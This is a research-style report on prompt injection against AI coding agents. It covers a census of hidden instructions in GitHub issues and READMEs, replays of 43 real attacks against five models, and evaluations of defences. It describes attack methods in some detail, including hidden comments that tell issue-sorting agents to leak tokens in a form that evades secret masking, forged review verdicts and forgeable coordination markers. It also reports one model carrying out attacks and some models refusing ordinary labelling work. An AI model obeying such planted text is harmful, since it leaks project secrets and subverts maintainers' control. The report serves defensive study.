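Demonstrations show that a stranger can misdirect a coding agent through a GitHub issue, but not how often strangers try. Nakibly and Babo published the first large count in November 2026. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of two million projects, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 examples in the issues, pull requests and comments, and 43 of those were attacks.

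### What the search covered

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, 95.1 million in all. The other 47.6 million items, including all the comments, came from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, and date back to August 2025. The archive has become very incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection, and it has not included the text of pull requests since October 2025.

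The census counts only text that GitHub hides from people, so it would miss some of the best-known demonstrations. The issue that leaked private projects through GitHub's MCP server was visible, as was the pull request title that Aonan Guan used to attack Claude Code. The search also left out rule files, source code and commit messages. The true number of attacks on GitHub is higher than the count by an unknown amount. The count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

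### From 4.9 million items to 2,281

Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for planted instructions, using a list of 3,721 typical phrases, such as variants of a request to ignore earlier instructions. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of these were false. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Programmers also discuss prompt injection on GitHub far more often than they attempt it. Another 29 false matches were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects attacks.

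The researchers therefore searched for hidden text, whatever its wording, and narrowed down the results in stages:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, apart from routine markers left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast model flagged as possible instructions to an AI | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
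| Items with hidden text that did not come from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Items that people confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 7,890 items, or 60% of those the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues and pull requests, with guidance inside HTML comments, and GitHub copies it into every new item. If a project's template contains a hidden instruction for agents to identify themselves, that instruction appears in hundreds of pull requests and seems to have been written by each contributor. The researchers detected these copies by comparing the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025.

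They then read all of the remaining 5,251 items. Most of those they rejected were ordinary notes, project owners' tests of their own agents, or markers meant for software that doesn't use AI. The models had been especially unreliable at recognising attacks. Only 32 of the 1,019 items they had labelled as attacks were real attacks, and they had given another 11 real attacks a different label. Relying on the models alone would have produced a count more than 20 times too high. Some attacks are probably still missing, because the models had discarded them before this reading.

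The researchers also excluded 30 items whose hidden shell commands targeted badly written CI jobs rather than an AI model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a burst of such attacks on 1 September 2026, when someone posted at least 83 items to 61 projects, most of them within 43 minutes. There is evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The burst contained almost twice as many posts as all the attacks on AI agents in the census, so a command hidden in an issue does not by itself show that the attacker was targeting an AI agent.

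### Four uses of hidden text

Nakibly and Babo sorted the findings by who would be harmed. They counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, regardless of who wrote the text. The same sentence can therefore fall into different groups. A project is configuring a tool when it tells its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

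| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent marks an issue as taken so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks GitHub Copilot to write its reviews in Japanese |
| Defensive notices | 345 | 15% | A project forbids agents to fill in a section meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An outsider asks an agent to send out its access token |

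About 40% of the text that steers an agent's writing sets the language, tone or format for a team's AI reviewer. Another 11% consists of agent work plans that their authors hid from human reviewers. One of these, in a project related to the data package pandas, includes a note that human reviewers can't see it. Only 6% is promotional. For example, the project screenpipe asks agents to add its header to every file they create, including files in other projects.

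Most defensive notices try to manage agents rather than catch them. In the researchers' own four-month collection, 56% of the notices keep agents away from parts of a pull request that a person should complete, and about 32% ask agents to identify themselves. Only 4% are traps, such as a request to put robot emojis in the title, which would reveal that an agent wrote the contribution. Three organisations, OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa, account for 69% of these notices, so the practice is not yet widespread.

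The results for READMEs were similar. Of the two million projects, 107 had hidden text for AI agents in their README. In 80 of these the text steered what agents wrote, in 23 it was defensive, and in 4 it was an attack. Only two of the attacks are distinct, and each also appears in a renamed copy of its project. In one, the project's lead developer tells language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other is an instruction for coding agents to download and run a large training job without asking the user to confirm.

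The two million projects were the ones with the most stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark or a "like". Attackers might prefer obscure projects, so Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from projects created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks.

### Who the attackers target and what they want

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. In the four months with complete coverage of new issues and pull requests, the census found 32 attacks, or about eight a month across all of public GitHub. Eleven of the 32 came from one account on a single day.

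That account filed the same issue in eleven of its own projects. Each issue told any agent that worked on it to star all the account's projects, follow the account and copy the project before fixing the bug. These requests are more a nuisance than a serious threat, but they make up a quarter of all the attacks.

Most of the others had more specific targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project runs. Of these, 17 addressed an agent that sorts new issues, 5 a CI agent and 2 a code reviewer. Nineteen of the 43 attacks, or 19 of 32 without the eleven nuisance issues, targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine attacks named the tools or output fields of the agent they targeted, which suggests that the attacker had read the project's configuration.

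The attacks had three kinds of goal:

- **Stealing secrets (19 attacks).** In July 2026, someone filed a plausible bug report on the Gemini CLI project. A hidden comment addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues and claimed that it was in a maintenance mode. It told the agent to copy its GitHub token into the job's settings, in an encoded form that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not recognise.
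- **Using the agent for a side job (16 attacks).** These include the eleven nuisance issues. In another case, the owner of a small game let a coding agent implement players' requests. One player asked for a new command and, in hidden text, for a secret award of a million points whenever anyone used it.
- **Forging the agent's verdict (8 attacks).** An issue on Microsoft's Agent Framework project contained a false note that someone had already reviewed it. The note told the sorting agent to report that the issue had passed its check.

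Some of the attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several projects on the list pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks, because such services can receive real secrets and the project can't tell whether the attacker is a researcher or intends to steal data. Without these six and the eleven nuisance issues, 26 attacks remain.

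The accounts behind the attacks were mostly well established. Of the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, half came from accounts at least 2.8 years old at the time, and only two came from accounts less than a month old. Blocking new accounts would therefore have stopped very few of these attacks.

On 10 November 2026, the researchers checked which of the 43 attacks were still online. The hidden text was intact in 34, one author had edited it, and eight items were gone. Seven of the eight were nuisance issues that the account's owner had deleted along with the projects. Microsoft's Wassette was the only project attacked by an outsider that had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but an agent that searches old issues can still read its text. Two attacks on OpenAI's Codex project had been online for seven months.

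### Markers that anyone can type

The largest group is projects that coordinate their own agents. The researchers added this group to their original plan after noticing that many projects use hidden comments as a noticeboard. In one system, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. If several agents have posted claims, the earliest claim wins.

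Nakibly and Babo confirmed that each marker was meant for AI agents by tracing it to the prompt or program that reads it, unless its wording made the reader obvious. Models read 986 of the 1,519 markers as instructions, and scripts in the projects' agent systems process the rest. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of the markers.

The use of hidden instructions for coordination is growing quickly. Between June and September 2026, it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and from 11 to 69 projects. Attacks showed no clear trend. The growth in coordination still depends on a few enthusiasts, since five projects account for 56% of all the markers. Almost half of the markers are in comments, which the archive covers sparsely, so the real number is probably much larger.

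These markers are a security risk because they are ordinary text in a public discussion. Anyone who can comment can view the page's raw text, copy a marker and post it again. If the agent or script that reads it does not check who posted it, an outsider's copy has the same effect as the original. A forged claim might only keep agents away from an issue, but a forged approval could get malicious code accepted. The census found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

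This attack remains speculative. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, and none of the 43 attacks copied a marker that a project really uses. The false note on the Agent Framework project came closest, but its author invented the format. A script can easily check a marker's author, because GitHub reports how each commenter is connected to the project. The check is harder for a model, which cannot reliably tell who wrote each part of the text it reads.

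### HTML comments and invisible characters

All 2,281 findings in issues, pull requests and comments were in HTML comments, because the researchers searched those pages only for HTML comments. The READMEs give better evidence of how instructions are hidden, because the search there also covered invisible Unicode characters, text hidden by a page's styling, and formulas in the same colour as the background. Of the 107 findings in READMEs, 105 were in HTML comments, one was hidden by styling and one used invisible characters.

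That single Unicode case was a hidden request for language models, "especially copilot", to praise every change by a named contributor and keep the request secret. It was not an attack. Invisible characters of any kind appeared in only 1,777 of the two million READMEs, or 0.09%. The researchers decoded all of them by hand and found mostly emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, and leftovers from copying and pasting. They also found demonstrations of hidden messages in projects about attacking AI systems.

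Attackers have good reason to prefer HTML comments, which need no special encoding and don't stand out because so many projects use them for harmless notes. But the result for invisible characters applies only to READMEs. The census did not search rule files, the type of file Karliner used in the demonstration with invisible characters.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could have worked by giving each one to five models. A short prompt told the model to act as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as one that labels issues. The model could request four tools, including a shell, but the researchers recorded its requests without running them. Each model answered once with the original text and once with the HTML comments removed.

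| Model | Attacks carried out | No answer | Warned about the attack | No answer without the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. In four attacks it requested commands or messages that would have exposed information about the machine or its settings, and in the other four it applied the attacker's labels. Seven of the eight attacks targeted agents that sort issues. These agents run on every new issue, so projects are likely to choose a small, cheap model such as Luna for them, even though it was the most vulnerable in the test.

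The four zeros do not prove that those models are immune. If an attack of this kind works with probability *p*, the chance that 43 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^43. The highest rate that fits the result at the 95% confidence level is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^43 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7%

A model that carried out none of the attacks could therefore still have a true attack success rate of up to about 7%, or about 9% if the eleven almost identical nuisance issues count as a single test.

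These rates also apply only to attacks like the ones in the census, which nobody had tuned against these models. Researchers who refined their planted text, or put it in a rule file, had far more success with other recent models. The replay could also underestimate the danger of multi-step attacks, because each model gave only one response. A real product might have protections that the test lacked.

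Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 16. This stopped the attack, but it would also have left a real issue unlabelled. Even after the researchers removed the hidden text, Opus gave no answer for 6 items and Sonnet for 4, apparently because of something in the visible text. Sonnet and Haiku often did better by completing the task and warning about the hidden instruction.

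When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any attack. This was guaranteed, because every attack was in a comment and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the model did not also take it without the comment. The result confirms that filtering out HTML comments, as GitHub does for Copilot cloud agent, removes this kind of attack, but the researchers did not test visible instructions here.

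The filter also removes the defensive notices, the reviewers' language settings and the markers that projects use to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what a project's own members and bots write. This approach would not have stopped the eleven nuisance issues, since their author owned the projects.

### Counts from the open web

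Coding agents also read web pages, where planted instructions are about as rare as on GitHub but have different purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions, or about 10 per million addresses, compared with 16 per million items on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo give the web figure as 13 per million, but they include instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found outside the 1.2 billion addresses, through two other search services.

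The two rates come from different methods. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, which could find visible instructions but would miss those in unfamiliar wording or other languages. About 43% of the phrase matches in Common Crawl were real instructions, compared with 7 of 123 on GitHub, perhaps because ordinary websites discuss prompt injection less.

The instructions came from only 285 websites, and the sites' own operators had written 81% of them. Including the other two services, the study found 15,387 instructions, some with more than one purpose. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense such as random numbers. A further purpose was protecting personal information or copyrighted text, which applied to 4,093 instructions, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. The GitHub attackers' main aims were rare here. Only 157 instructions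 contained destructive or other system commands, and 13 were meant to extract hidden information.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. When the researchers converted the pages to plain text, the models followed 3.9% of the instructions, and small models followed 8%. With the original HTML, the models followed 1.1%. The conversion deletes the code that shows a passage was hidden but keeps the passage itself, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. A tool that cleans up web pages for its model could therefore make an attack more likely to work unless it also removes the hidden text. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the original HTML, because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages that were too long for the model.

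In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to deter AI agents, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious instructions looked like experiments by individual website owners, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could represent very few pages.

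These searches may miss attacks like one discovered in December 2026. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* summarises a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group found 531 websites with an identical text file that advertises a backup service to coding agents. An agent that follows the file's instructions copies a project's entire saved history to an outside server at the start and end of each session. Almost all of the sites with a known server address were in two neighbouring parts of one hosting company's network, which suggests a single operator.

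The file contains no hidden text and no request to ignore earlier instructions, so a search for hidden text would not find it, and a search for typical attack phrases probably wouldn't either. It even advises the agent never to upload passwords. Unit 42 did not know how long the file had been online or whether any agent had followed it.

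## Tests of defences

When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the attacks in their GitHub census, no model carried out any of them. The same filter would not stop an instruction in visible text. Other defences also have gaps, which depend on whether the defence changes the text the model reads, the model's behaviour, the checks on its output or the agent's powers. A useful test counts both the attacks a defence misses and the legitimate work it blocks, because a tool could stop every attack by refusing every request.

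### Filtering what the model reads

Before an agent reads a text, an injection detector estimates whether the text contains planted instructions. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on rule files. They collected 100 harmless files from public repositories and made a malicious copy of each by inserting text from PackHallu, their method for making an agent swap one package for another.

| Detector | How it works | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
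|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | A small classifier trained on examples of prompt injection | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | A small classifier from Meta | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Gives a model a secret key to repeat, together with the file, and raises an alarm if the model fails | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-5 whether the file contains an injection | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | Looks for signs of injection in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11% |

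PromptArmor missed the fewest attacks but flagged a third of the harmless files. Wang and colleagues attribute its false alarms to the fact that rule files consist of instructions to an agent. An instruction to a model is suspicious in itself in an email or a web page, but in a rule file the detector has to determine whether it serves the project, and many projects have good reasons to prefer one package over another.

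Half the files in this test were malicious. In practice the share is probably far lower, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one rule file in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 files, PIShield would catch 79 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 11,000 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 140 would be real. Developers would soon ignore the warnings. PackHallu's search also did not take the detectors into account, so an attacker who tuned the text to avoid them might evade detection more often.

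A simpler kind of filter removes text by format, such as HTML comments or invisible characters, regardless of its meaning or author. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it lets visible instructions through and deletes harmless text in the same format, such as the markers that projects use to coordinate their agents. Removing every invisible character also introduces spelling errors into Persian text, which needs some of them.

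Filtering by author removes what outsiders wrote, whether visible or hidden. The filter relies on GitHub's record of each commenter's connection to the project, which outsiders can't change by what they write in a comment. That record is the kind of evidence from outside the text that Fei and colleagues' theorem requires.

The filter is a problem for projects that want outside help, because an agent that sorts bug reports has to read what strangers write. The filter also has to cover everything the agent fetches later. If only maintainers can start an agent but the agent then opens a stranger's comment, the stranger's text still reaches the model. The filter does not protect against a poisoned rule file that a maintainer imports, because the file then counts as the maintainer's own.

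### Adding security rules to the prompt

Developers who use a model through an outside provider usually can't retrain it, but they can add rules to its system prompt. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such rules. In one version, the model extracted warning signs, such as commands and file paths, from descriptions of known attacks. In the other, it worked out what agents should have noticed in cases where they had complied with a harmful request.

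The result is a security skill of up to 10,000 characters, or about 2,400 tokens. Unlike an ordinary skill, it is included in full in the system prompt from the start. Otherwise, a malicious first request could influence the model before the rules were loaded.

The researchers tested six models on RedCode, a set of harmful requests for coding agents. They compared a single document covering all 27 kinds of harmful command with narrower documents of the same maximum length. Each range in the table covers the results for the two ways of writing the rules.

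| Defence | Harmful commands carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that checks each request | 42.7% |
| One document for all 27 kinds | 40.1–43.6% |
| One document for each of four related groups | 35.4–36.2% |
| One document for each kind | 10.1–14.5% |

The last row applies only if the operator knows in advance which kind of attack to expect. A general-purpose coding agent needs the broad document, which did about as well as Llama Guard. The broad document worked better against requests to write malware, reducing the average severity of the output from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

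Part of the loss in the broader documents came from how the model condensed the rules. When Wu and colleagues instead joined the narrow documents for each group and cut the result to the same length, the rate fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. The joined text kept more of the concrete rules about dangerous tools and paths.

One model's results also make the broad document look better than it probably is. With the rules derived from past failures, GPT-oss-120B carried out only 7.4% of the harmful commands, while the other five models averaged 46.7%. GPT-oss-120B refused almost none of the requests, but most of its attempts failed, so the document may have made the model worse at using its tools for any purpose.

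The researchers can't rule this out, because they measured how often models refused legitimate work, not how often they completed it. When the rules came from known attacks, models refused an average of 0.11–0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. Rules based on past failures were riskier, and in the worst case one model refused 16.3% of the tasks. The extra text accounts for 2.4–12% of the tokens in a ten-step session.

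SkillShield's value against indirect prompt injection is still speculative. RedCode does not separate requests by source, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in project files. The rules help a model recognise a dangerous command, so they might stop a planted request to search for passwords. They would probably do less against PackHallu, because importing an unfamiliar package does not look dangerous.

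### Training the model

Model developers can train models to resist prompt injection, and they now publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) describes the June results for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises the GPT-5.6 results from an August update. All three models now have successors.

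| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
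| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection in several settings | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection in several settings | Rate per attempt | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection in several settings | Rate per attempt | 2.94% |

On the graphical interface, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200. The actual rate was lower, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently and failed on others after enough attempts.

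The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

The coding result for Fable 5 is about a fifth of that for Opus 4.8, but the improvement was not general. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, is broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its resistance to attacks on agents. However, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

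OpenAI's tests used GPT-Red, a model trained to find successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of its direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The failure rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times higher. Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three models but was the only model to carry out any attacks in the census replay. A model's rank in one test is therefore weak evidence of its rank in another.

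These low rates also don't apply to rule files. OpenAI defines an indirect attack as one in material that reaches the model through a tool. A model can be trained to distrust such material, but a coding agent is supposed to follow its rule files. GPT-5.5, for example, almost always obeyed PackHallu's text when a task needed pandas.

### Checking packages and commands

The simplest defence against invented packages is to look up each package name in the registry and reject any that is missing. This catches invented names that nobody has registered, but it fails against slopsquatting because a name passes the check once an attacker has registered it.

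*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* adds warning signs that remain after registration. Its detector extracts the imported names from Python code and looks them up on PyPI. If a name is missing, the detector gives a 98% probability that the model invented it. If the package exists but is less than 180 days old, the detector looks for three further signs:

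- The package has had only one release (40%).
- The author field is empty or contains a placeholder (30%).
- The summary is missing or only one word long (25%).

If several signs apply, the detector uses the highest percentage. Multiplying the probabilities would treat the signs as independent, although all three depend on the package being new.

The three percentages are the researchers' own estimates, and the detector revises them as people check its warnings. The estimate for an empty author field starts as if 3 of 10 earlier warnings had been correct. After *s* correct warnings and *f* false ones, it becomes:

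(3 + *s*) / (10 + *s* + *f*)

Twenty false alarms in a row would lower it from 30% to 10%. A project can choose its own thresholds, for example by sending packages above 20% to a person and blocking only those above 90%.

The researchers ran the detector on 1,734 programs written by six models. Ordinary prompts produced almost no invented names, probably because they called for well-known libraries. A second set asked for obscure or invented libraries, and there the new signs added ten warnings that a registry check would have missed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

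The detector flags more packages, but the difference does not show that it catches attacks. All ten warnings were about two real packages, and the researchers did not judge either to be malicious. Six came from one prompt that named the package. The detector also can't identify attacks on a genuine package's dependencies.

A blunter rule is to refuse every package below a certain age, which gives registries and security companies time to find and remove malware. The rule works regardless of how the agent got the package's name, so it would stop a newly published package that PackHallu recommends as well as one whose name a model invented. However, developers must wait to use legitimate new packages, and an attacker can wait until a malicious package is old enough to be accepted. If the rule also applies to new versions, it delays security fixes. Attackers can't get around a list of approved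 packages just by waiting, but someone has to maintain the list.

The traditional safeguard for commands is to have a person approve them before they run. Huang and colleagues used published reports to rate the risk of seven AI development tools, and gave lower ratings to those that require approval before acting. The ratings ranged from low-to-medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code to high for Cline.

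Asking users to approve actions works only if they read what they approve. Huang and colleagues point out that Cursor users tire of repeated requests and may accept a whole batch, including a malicious command. The interface may also cut off part of the text that would reveal the attack. Asking less often saves users' attention for risky actions, but software then has to decide which actions are risky.

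### Limiting what the agent can do

Even if some attacks will always get through, a designer can limit the damage a misled model can do. OpenAI adopted this principle in its March 2026 guidance on prompt injection, according to the security company Penligent. Willison (2026) endorses similar advice from another security blogger, who recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

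A sandbox confines the agent's commands to a separate environment, such as a container or virtual machine. If the agent deletes files or runs malware there, the developer's own files survive. But someone eventually runs the code the agent writes outside the sandbox, where any security flaw or malicious package in it can cause harm.

Narrow credentials limit what the agent can reach through other services. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the GitHub MCP leak, whatever the planted issue contained. However, a developer who wants work done across several projects has to grant access for each one.

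Network limits allow the agent to contact only approved addresses, which makes it harder to send stolen data to an attacker's server. They don't help if an approved service can publish the data. The PromptPwnd attack leaked the keys through a GitHub issue, and the job needed access to GitHub. An agent allowed to contact a package registry can download a malicious package from it.

Unlike a detector, these limits do not depend on how the attacker words the text. They can also help against attacks that don't use prompt injection. In an attack that prompted Willison's advice, the model never followed an instruction from the malicious website. The environment misled it in another way, and a sandbox would still have contained the damage.

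How much an access limit reduces a tool's usefulness depends on how much access the task needs. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests on GitHub jobs, one small limit did not reduce usefulness, while stricter ones stopped an ordinary review task from working.

A more ambitious design prevents untrusted text from choosing actions at all. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a library to the version recommended on a web page. The work could proceed as follows:

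1. A planning model sees only the developer's request. It writes a fixed plan to read the page, extract the version number and edit the project file.
2. A second model reads the page. It has no tools and can return only a version number.
3. An ordinary program checks that the answer has the form of a version number and passes it to the editing step.

An instruction on the page to run a command has no effect, because the second model can't run commands and the plan has no step for it. The page can still supply the number of a version with a known flaw, because the design protects only the choice of actions and has no way to check whether the data is true.

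This design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. Debugging is harder, because the agent has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. If the planning model reads the message, whoever wrote it regains some influence over the agent's actions, but if the model can't read it, the agent may be unable to fix the bug.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who studies a particular defence and revises the attack until it works. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested AI code reviewers, which rejected most of the dangerous changes when the descriptions were plain but accepted almost all of them once the attacker had revised the descriptions. Jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers for themselves, follow the same pattern. Fixed disguises now rarely work on the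 leading models, but attacks that another model rewrites after each refusal still succeed.

Even two fixed tests can give opposite impressions of the same defence. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, agents protected by Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detector carried out 67.6% of plainly worded harmful commands, about as many as without protection. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in a standard role-play template, the rate fell to 0.2%, because the detector recognised the template.

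The role-play wording had the opposite effect on SkillShield. With the broad document based on past failures, the share of harmful commands carried out rose from 40.1% to 47.8%. The researchers had not tuned this wording against SkillShield, so the result does not show how well SkillShield would work against an attacker who had done so.

Defenders can object that adaptive tests give the attacker too much help, since someone who plants an issue on GitHub may have only one chance and may never see how the agent responds. This objection is reasonable for a private agent with an unusual set-up, but weaker for a commercial product, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

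Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. Later results from the Fable 5 coding test and OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red show success rates of a few percent or less, even though both used attackers built to find weaknesses. This is encouraging, but a developer's own attacker can find only the weaknesses it is equipped to look for. Withholding a permission is a more reliable defence, because no rewording of the text can make a token do something GitHub does not allow.

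### An issue-labelling agent with and without a shell

A public project might use a model to label new issues. In one set-up, the model works as an agent with a shell, and the server holds a token that can change the project's code. In another, the model has no tools. It receives the issue and a list of permitted labels, and returns one label. An ordinary program checks that the label is on the list and applies it with a token that the model cannot access.

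Now suppose that a stranger's issue fools the model completely.

| Possible harm | Agent with a shell and secrets | Model that can only choose a label |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's commands | Yes | No |
| Publishing keys and passwords | Yes | No |
| Changing the project's code | Yes | No |
| Applying the wrong label | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding a serious bug report among minor ones | Yes | Yes |
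| Starting another job that reacts to a label | Yes | Yes, if that label is on the list |
| Wasting money | Yes, over many steps | Only the cost of one short answer per issue |

GPT-5.6 Luna carried out eight attacks in the census replay. The restricted set-up would have prevented the four that aimed to expose information, but the other four, which applied the attacker's labels, could still succeed if those labels were on the list.

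The project can reduce the remaining harm by leaving out labels that start a release or record a security approval. It should also keep secrets out of the model's context, because even a choice among 16 labels can reveal four bits of information, which could leak a secret gradually over many issues.

The restricted model is less useful because it can't search older issues for duplicates or run the code to reproduce a bug. An ordinary program could do the search and add the results to the prompt. Reproducing a bug needs a shell, but that work can happen in a separate sandbox that contains no secrets, after a maintainer has looked at the issue.

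### Matching defences to quirks

The table matches each quirk of language models with the defence that addresses it most directly.

| Quirk | Defence | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models read instructions and data in one sequence | Limit tools, credentials and network access | One small change blocked three of nine attacks on GitHub jobs at no measured cost | False data, and misuse of the powers the agent still has |
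| Models can mistake forged role markers for real ones | Split the markers into ordinary tokens | Lowers success on most open models tested, but an adaptive attacker regains most of the loss | Text that imitates the user's style |
| Models read text that people cannot see | Remove hidden text by outsiders | No census attack worked without its HTML comments | Visible instructions, and hidden text by insiders |
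| Models handle some tokens badly | Split the affected string differently | Repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens | The other 15%; attacks on coding tools are still speculative |
| Models invent package names | Set a minimum package age or use an approved list | Registry checks fail after registration, and the metadata detector has yet to catch a known attack | Patient attackers and compromised dependencies |
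| Descriptions change a model's judgement of code | Hide descriptions, commit messages and comments from the AI reviewer | Restored detection in 28 of 32 accepted changes | Misleading names in the code itself |
| Summaries lose track of who wrote what | Keep each message's role in a separate field while summarising | No forged approvals in the summaries of four agents that do this | Tools that then present the whole summary as the user's words |

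## What surveys conclude and why success rates differ

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot published a review of 78 studies on prompt injection against coding agents. They report in the abstract that the attack success rate is above 85% when attackers adapt to a defence. Yet four of the five models in the replay of real GitHub attacks carried out none of them. Both results can be accurate, because researchers use "attack success rate" for several measurements.

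### How the review chose and sorted its studies

Maloyan and Namiot searched four collections of research papers for work published from January 2024 to December 2025. They found 183 papers and kept 78, all about language model systems that use tools or outside data. Each paper had to present a new attack, a defence or an experiment, and preprints were eligible.

The review classifies attacks by route (the user's own prompt, content the agent reads, or a protocol such as MCP), by form (plain language, misleading code, or images and sound), and by whether they act once, persist or spread. For example, if a sentence planted in a README makes an agent change its own settings, the attack arrives through content, uses plain language and persists.

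Maloyan and Namiot conclude that filters are not enough and that designers should limit what agents can do. They propose four levels of human oversight. An agent could read project files silently and edit them with a visible log, but it would have to ask before running shell commands or using the network, and it could never access credentials.

The review's abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction gives 31 and 12. The abstract also dates the studies from 2021 to 2026, which doesn't match the search period. The abstract of the journal version has the same figures.

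### What "over 85%" rests on

A meta-analysis normally combines experiments that measured the same thing and gives more weight to more precise ones. Maloyan and Namiot call their work a meta-analysis, but they restated the results of individual studies and ran no experiments of their own. They took their rates mainly from three sources. One of these, *IDEsaster*, reports more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, so the figure probably comes from one of the other two.

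In *MCPSecBench* (2025), Yang, Wu and Chen tried 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, Cursor and an OpenAI model, 15 times each. They report that over 85% of the attack types, not of the trials, compromised at least one of the three. Fifteen of the 17 types (88%) worked every time on at least one product, which would explain the figure.

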